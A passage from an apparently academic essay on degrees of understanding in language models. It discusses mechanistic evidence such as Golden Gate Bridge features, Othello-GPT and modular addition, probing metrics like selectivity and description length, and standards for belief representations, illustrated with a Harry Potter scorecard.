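In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Beckmann and Queloz try to describe what this wider organisation would look like. They start from the idea, which they trace to Wittgenstein and others, that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by the kind of connection involved, each with its own kind of evidence from inside models.

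For Beckmann and Queloz, *conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Their main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder. It activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, on descriptions that don't name it and on photographs of it. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present, although similar bridges may activate it weakly. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also include connections based on a concept's meaning, such as that between "cat" and "mammal". They think feed-forward layers supply these by adding related features once the main one is active.

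*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts through facts, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. In an idealised model with one neuron for the bridge and one for the city, a single large weight between them could store this fact, but real models spread it over many weights.

This tier also includes keeping track of things that change. The best evidence for that comes from Othello-GPT, a model with GPT-2's design trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A move can flip many discs at once, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues (2023) withheld from training every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still made legal moves in them. The researchers could read the board off its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but only with fairly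 complex probes.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that much simpler probes work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also changed the board inside the model, for instance by flipping a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the changed board. A sceptic could say that the probes alone prove little, because one could also work out the position of the jet streams from a climate model's variables, and nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams. But that comparison includes no equivalent of changing the board. Near the end of a game, though, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board and more on shortcuts.

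*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that explains them. Researchers trained a tiny model to add numbers that wrap around at 113, the way hours wrap around at 12, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the new ones right. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add a and b, it in effect gives each possible answer c the score

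Σ cos(2πk · (a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, which set how fast each circle turns. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 scores 1 on every circle. With k = 1 alone, 14 would score 0.998, so the margin would be tiny. With k = 2 alone, 69 would also score 0.998, but it scores about −1 when k = 1, so the two circles together rule it out. Only the right answer does well on all of them.

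Beckmann and Queloz caution that language models use many mechanisms at once, some of which involve understanding in their sense while others are memorised text or crude shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another promotes basketball. Models also contain circuits that follow the logic of an argument correctly, but circuits that respond to whether the statements sound plausible can outweigh them. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Since correct answers may come from any of these mechanisms, success on a test is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a person.

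### Which of these could GPT-2 have?

The evidence on GPT-2's neurons only weakly supports the claim that the model has a conceptual understanding of named entities, since even high-scoring labels were unreliable and swapping a single neuron never changed an answer as predicted. Sparse autoencoder features are closer to the evidence Beckmann and Queloz use. They would want to know whether GPT-2's Gandalf feature activates on descriptions that don't name him, and whether amplifying it makes the model write about him, but nobody seems to have tested either.

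There is better evidence that GPT-2 connects entities through facts. The causal tracing results for the Space Needle fit state-of-the-world understanding of fixed facts, although they don't depend on any entity having its own neuron. GPT-2 was much worse at tracking changes, as Marcus's trophy example showed. Othello-GPT shows what GPT-2's design can learn from game records, but not what GPT-2 itself learned from web pages.

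GPT-2 may have a form of principled understanding. Hanna and colleagues (2023) found a circuit in GPT-2 small that compares numbers, so if a war began in 1732, the model predicts that it ended in a later year. Beckmann and Queloz list this among circuits that models develop in ordinary training. The circuit is unrelated to the Harry Potter example, but it suggests that a model can have a higher kind of understanding in one area while lacking a lower kind in another.

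### Is conceptual understanding just detection?

One could object that the lowest of these tiers is just detection under another name. In the version of this objection that Beckmann and Queloz consider, any model that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so a correlation with the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show that a feature is *about* the bridge. They reply that the feature also has the right effects on what the model writes.

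This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a text search can have effects too. Suppose a program deletes every paragraph that contains "Potter". The match controls the output, but the program understands no more than one that only finds the word. If we gave it a list of 500 names and descriptions of Harry Potter in thirty languages, including "the Boy Who Lived", it would connect many ways of referring to one character and act on the result, but most people would still call it a search. A model that learned these connections and could apply them to descriptions it had never seen would be more impressive, but only because it was better at detection.

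Beckmann and Queloz have a stronger answer for general concepts, because they also require connections such as the one from "cat" to "mammal", which a search for "cat" lacks. This works less well for individuals, because hardly anything about Michael Jordan follows from the concept of him alone. He played basketball, but he would have been the same person if he had become a dentist. Beckmann and Queloz count his sport as a fact about the world, which belongs to the next tier. For a real person, then, their conceptual tier requires little more than recognising him under many descriptions, which the objection calls detection.

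Fictional characters may be different. J. K. Rowling made Harry Potter a wizard, and a boy with no connection to magic would arguably be another character with the same name. If so, "wizard" is part of the concept of Harry Potter in a way that "basketball player" isn't part of the concept of Michael Jordan. A neuron or feature that responded to Harry Potter however he was described, but never made the model more likely to treat him as a wizard, would then not amount even to conceptual understanding.

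## Why ask how much a model represents, and how could it be measured?

GPT-2 XL connected "decapitated" with cutting but rarely with heads, so a "yes" or "no" to whether it understood the word would leave out part of what we know. Beckmann and Queloz want to get past the yes-or-no question. One alternative is to ask how much a model represents and which connections it has.

We already judge how well people understand something partly by how much they know about it. A child who has seen one film knows that Harry Potter is a boy with a scar who goes to a school for wizards. Someone who has read all seven books understands him much better and can explain why Snape, a teacher who disliked Harry, kept protecting him.

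Measuring how much a model represents also lets us compare models that we would otherwise just say don't understand. When researchers replaced a key word in pairs of sentences, GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large were both less consistent than chance, but RoBERTa-large was much closer to chance.

### Degrees of understanding in philosophy

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, starts from the best possible understanding of a thing. He argues that philosophers have tended to start at the wrong end, by looking for the minimum someone needs to understand it at all. His "full account" of a thing consists of all the truths that describe it and its place among other things. People understand the thing as well as possible if they know the full account and their knowledge is well connected, so that they hold each belief because of the facts that support or explain it. The closer someone comes to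 this ideal, the better they understand the thing.

Kelp uses an example about litmus paper that turned red to argue that understanding requires connections between facts. Someone knows four facts about the paper, including that only acids turn blue litmus paper red, that the sample was an acid and that this is why the paper changed colour. But they heard each fact in a different language and haven't yet put them together. They understand little, even though one of the facts is the explanation itself, and learning more facts in the same way wouldn't help much. A language model could be in a similar position if it completed "Harry Potter's parents were" with "murdered" but never used this when asked why his aunt and uncle brought him up.

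Fictional characters don't fit this account easily, because Kelp requires the thing understood to be actual. On this account, someone can understand Barack Obama but not his twin sister, because he doesn't have one. Read strictly, this means that nobody understands Harry Potter. The obvious solution is that the books are actual, so someone can know that "in the books, Harry goes to Hogwarts" is true and connect it to other truths.

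Philosophers also disagree about whether every falsehood lowers the degree of understanding. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that limiting understanding to truths is too restrictive, because science relies on models and idealisations that are strictly false. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she likewise argues that understanding a whole subject can't consist only of true beliefs. Rancourt (2014) goes further, arguing that people can come to understand something better while their beliefs become less accurate overall. For example, a reader who thinks that everyone in Slytherin, one of the houses at Hogwarts, is wicked will be wrong about some characters but may follow the plot better than a reader with no opinion.

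In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Kelp argues that his view of understanding as a form of knowledge explains comparisons between people better than Elgin's view does. If Elgin is right, a test that gives credit only for true statements could underrate a model with a useful simplification.

Another tradition identifies understanding with abilities. Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosopher Hills (2015) for the idea that understanding helps people deal with new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. Kelp objects that a being who knew everything but never drew an inference would still understand everything. Kelp may be right, but we can observe a language model's knowledge only through what it does and what happens inside it, so any practical measure has to start there.

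### Recognition, facts and consistency

Researchers could measure recognition by mixing names and descriptions of Harry Potter with descriptions of other characters and checking which ones activate a neuron, feature or probe. If a neuron activates on 18 of 20 descriptions of Harry and 6 of 20 descriptions of Ron Weasley, its hit rate is 0.9 and its false alarm rate is 0.3. The difference, 0.6, is a fairer score than the hit rate alone because it accounts for false alarms.

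The score also depends on the variety of descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for eyes that fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, but also on the colon in the smiley ":)". A test of only ordinary sentences would have missed this. Even a perfect recognition score would show only that the model connects different ways of referring to Harry, which a long enough list could also do.

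The share of known facts that a model recovers measures something such a list would lack. Researchers can ask multiple-choice questions and correct the score for guessing. With four options, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 55% right has a corrected score of

(0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4

The difficulty is deciding which facts to include. A set of questions about the films' most famous scenes would give a higher score than one about minor characters, and Kelp's full account doesn't come divided into a fixed number of facts. The score also doesn't measure whether the facts are connected, so a model could get 0.4 by memorising isolated sentences.

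Consistency tests come closer to measuring connections. Researchers ask the same question in several ways and check whether the answer stays the same, then negate the question and check whether the answer changes. They need both checks because a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass the first check but fail the second.

We can use these tests without knowing the right answer. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but we know it is one or the other. A model that is confident of both must be wrong about one of them. But a model can also be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always says Harry went to Eton, however we phrase the question.

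### The size of an intervention's effect

A model's answers don't show which internal states produced them, so researchers also measure how much the answers change when they alter a state. Reversing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, impaired recall about Obama far more than recall about Trump. The difference between the two effects is a reasonable measure of how much recall about Obama in particular depends on the neuron's direction.

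However, the number depends on how strong the intervention is and which neurons it includes. Several neurons may matter together even if none matters alone. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding such groups reliably would mean ablating every possible combination, which isn't feasible in a large network. GPT-2 small has about 679 million pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Researchers use shortcuts instead, which can miss the right group.

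A large effect also doesn't mean that the altered state contains much information. Tearing Harry's entry out of a book's index can make everything the book says about him hard to find, even though the entry contains only page numbers. The Obama neuron may work like that index entry.

### How much information can a probe extract?

Probes measure information more directly. We used mutual information earlier to show that a text search carries information about Harry Potter, but as a measure of what a model represents, it has the drawback of ignoring how hard the information is to extract. Processing a text can't add to the information it contains about who is mentioned, so by this measure, GPT-2's last layer can't carry more information about Harry than the tokens it started from.

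*Usable information* takes the difficulty into account by limiting which probes are allowed:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the label, such as whether a passage is about Harry, and X is the model's activations. H(Y) is the uncertainty we start with, as in the formula for mutual information, but H(Y | X) is now the lowest average uncertainty that any probe in a chosen class can reach. A probe's uncertainty about a passage is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label.

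Suppose half of the passages are about Harry, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe assigns about 96% probability to each answer it gives and is right 96% of the time, it leaves about 0.25 bits of uncertainty. The activations then contain 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits of information that linear probes can use.

The choice of probe class can change the result completely. Suppose exactly one of two neurons fires when a passage is about Harry. In other passages, either both fire or neither does, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe extracts 0 bits because no weighted sum of the activations separates the two cases. A probe with a small hidden layer can extract the full 1 bit. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, show that no probe can extract more than the mutual information.

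Linear probes are a sensible default for GPT-2 because a neuron, like a linear probe, starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe can extract information from the residual stream, a neuron in the next layer could in principle respond to that information directly. The model may need several more steps to use information that only a more complex probe can extract, or may never use it.

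### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A powerful probe might simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to check. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of 45 tags and used it every time the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Since these tags follow no pattern, the probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

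selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier for a probe to identify each word.

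The same idea works for knowledge about places. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tests whether probes can tell which countries share a border, and compares them with probes trained on shuffled labels. For tasks where the answer is a number, it reports how much smaller the error is than with shuffled labels:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

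If a probe's estimates of cities' latitudes were off by 6 degrees on average, and by 15 degrees when it was trained on shuffled labels, the proportional reduction in error would be 1 − 6/15, or 0.6.

A control should match the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states from step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results still did better than these controls.

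A probe for Harry Potter could take a shortcut, most likely by detecting the string "Potter". To test for this, researchers could shuffle the labels only among passages that contain "Potter", some about Harry and some about Beatrix. A probe that detects only the name would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% accurate on random tags. It ranked worst on selectivity among the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that success on random tags can come only from the probe. But memorising the tags is easier when the model's activations clearly identify each word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the model.

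### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, Bob needs little extra information. In the simpler of their two methods, called online coding, this happens in stages:

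1. Alice sends the first few labels without any compression.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with more and more labels until Bob has them all.

The total number of bits is the description length. Suppose Alice has 100 yes-or-no labels and sends the first 10 at 1 bit each. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take 0.15 bits each and the total is about 24 bits. With another model's activations, the probe might give correct labels a probability of only 0.6 for the next 40 and reach 0.9 for the last 50, for a total of about 47 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the lower total means that the information is easier to find in the first model's activations.

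Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with ELMo. On its first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones.

The contrast was even clearer for the input to that layer. There the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. Yet the real tags took far fewer bits (173,000) than the random ones (302,000). The probe could memorise the random tags but needed many more examples to do it.

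Description length is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how much a model represents, because it reflects how easy the information is to find, whether or not the model uses it.

### A scorecard for Harry Potter

Suppose researchers tested two models on Harry Potter and got these invented scores:

| | Recognition | Facts | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
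| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two models have the same average score but different strengths. Model A identifies Harry under almost any description, but it gets less than half of the facts about him right and its answers often contradict each other. Model B misses him more often but gets more of the facts right. Model A is better for finding every passage about Harry in a library. If a task requires all three abilities, and we treat the scores as independent chances of success, model A succeeds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18% of the time and model B 0.6³ ≈ 22%.

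The separate scores can also help researchers decide what to investigate next. Model A probably has a good internal signal for Harry, so researchers might look for the point where later layers fail to connect it to facts. For model B, they might first check which descriptions it fails to recognise.

A fuller scorecard would include intervention effects and usable information. These are even harder to average, since an intervention effect might be a change in recall and usable information a number of bits. A profile can list them side by side without implying that they measure the same thing.

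### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar profile for beliefs. They ask whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks to decide what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Here is how they might apply to Harry Potter:

| Standard | What it requires | A possible test |
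|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer | The probe reads "true" for Harry attending Hogwarts and "false" for Harry attending Eton |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically | Harry being a wizard and Harry not being a wizard get opposite marks |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the marks works across subjects | One probe works for his school, his family and other characters |
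| Use | The marks affect what the model writes in the way beliefs would | If researchers reverse the mark for "Harry can talk to snakes", the model has him run from one |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that meeting only one of these standards isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes for accuracy, and the probes could tell true sentences from false ones on a variety of topics, but none of the sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. In a set of well-known facts, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may detect one of those instead.

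Coherence alone is also too weak. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for an internal signal that behaves consistently when a sentence is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, partly because "most Westerners believe this" follows nearly the same logical pattern as "this is true".

There is some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false sentences could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use a probe trained on one subject to identify its beliefs about another.

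Use is the hardest standard to test. Researchers can predict what a model should write if they change a noun from plural to singular, but beliefs have no fixed effect on the output. For example, a model that is trying to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a general loss of skill. If researchers reverse a model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that belief.

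Unlike their examples, "Harry attends Hogwarts" is true in the Harry Potter books but not in the real world. A probe trained on geography might correctly mark it as false, while one trained on plot summaries might correctly mark it as true. Researchers would have to decide which kind of truth they are looking for before testing for accuracy or uniformity.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a representation meets the four standards, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. They set no threshold, but if nothing in a model meets the standards reasonably well, they doubt that it is useful to say the model has beliefs.

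### Objections to measuring by degrees

Critics can object that scores for detection, recall and consistency never amount to understanding if a necessary ingredient is missing. Searle's Chinese room argument applies to any program, so for him a higher score would only mean better manipulation of symbols. This is a fair objection to treating the scorecard as a measure of understanding, but understanding can have necessary ingredients and still come in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, people must commit themselves sufficiently to a theory of a subject to understand it. How well they then understand it depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how justified their commitment is.

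On that account, GPT-2 might not understand recycling at all, because it defended and opposed recycling in the same sentence and so seems committed to neither view. GPT-2 would still connect recycling with the environment, and researchers could still measure how strongly. If what it lacks is commitment, or the connections that Kelp requires, they can test for that too, but no score described here would detect conscious experience.

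Another objection is that degrees need an agreed scale, and nothing about Harry Potter determines how to weight the scores. The two models above tie only because the average weights each score equally. If we count recognition twice, model A scores higher, 0.675 to 0.6, and if we count facts twice, it scores lower, 0.55 to 0.6.

This rules out a single ranking of all models but still allows many comparisons. A model that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would be better than both A and B under any weights. Rancourt appeals to the methods people already use to compare degrees of understanding in everyday life, education and psychology. A teacher can often see that one pupil understands a book better than another without being able to say by how much.

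Someone who asks whether GPT-2 understands who Harry Potter is may also reasonably feel that a table of scores avoids the question. Kelp's account offers a way to answer it. He thinks a plain statement that someone understands something is true if they know enough about it for a task that the context determines. In an example he discusses from Wilkenfeld (2013), primary school teachers might say that a person understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee appointing a professor of geography would have to say that the same person doesn't. We could likewise say that a model understands Harry Potter well enough to sort passages but not to explain the plot. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know whether the model has a mind, and they should be told that the scores don't address that.

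Finally, some decisions need a threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine language models that interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. An employer has to decide whether to rely on such a model, so an answer of "to some degree" isn't enough. A threshold is easier to defend if it is based on a measurement and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a library wants to tag passages about Harry Potter, and missing one is four times as bad as tagging an unrelated passage. If a probe's probabilities are reliable, the library should tag every passage with a probability above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

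The threshold should also apply to the ability that matters. If the library needed a recognition score of at least 0.8, it would accept model A and reject model B, whereas a threshold on the average couldn't separate them.
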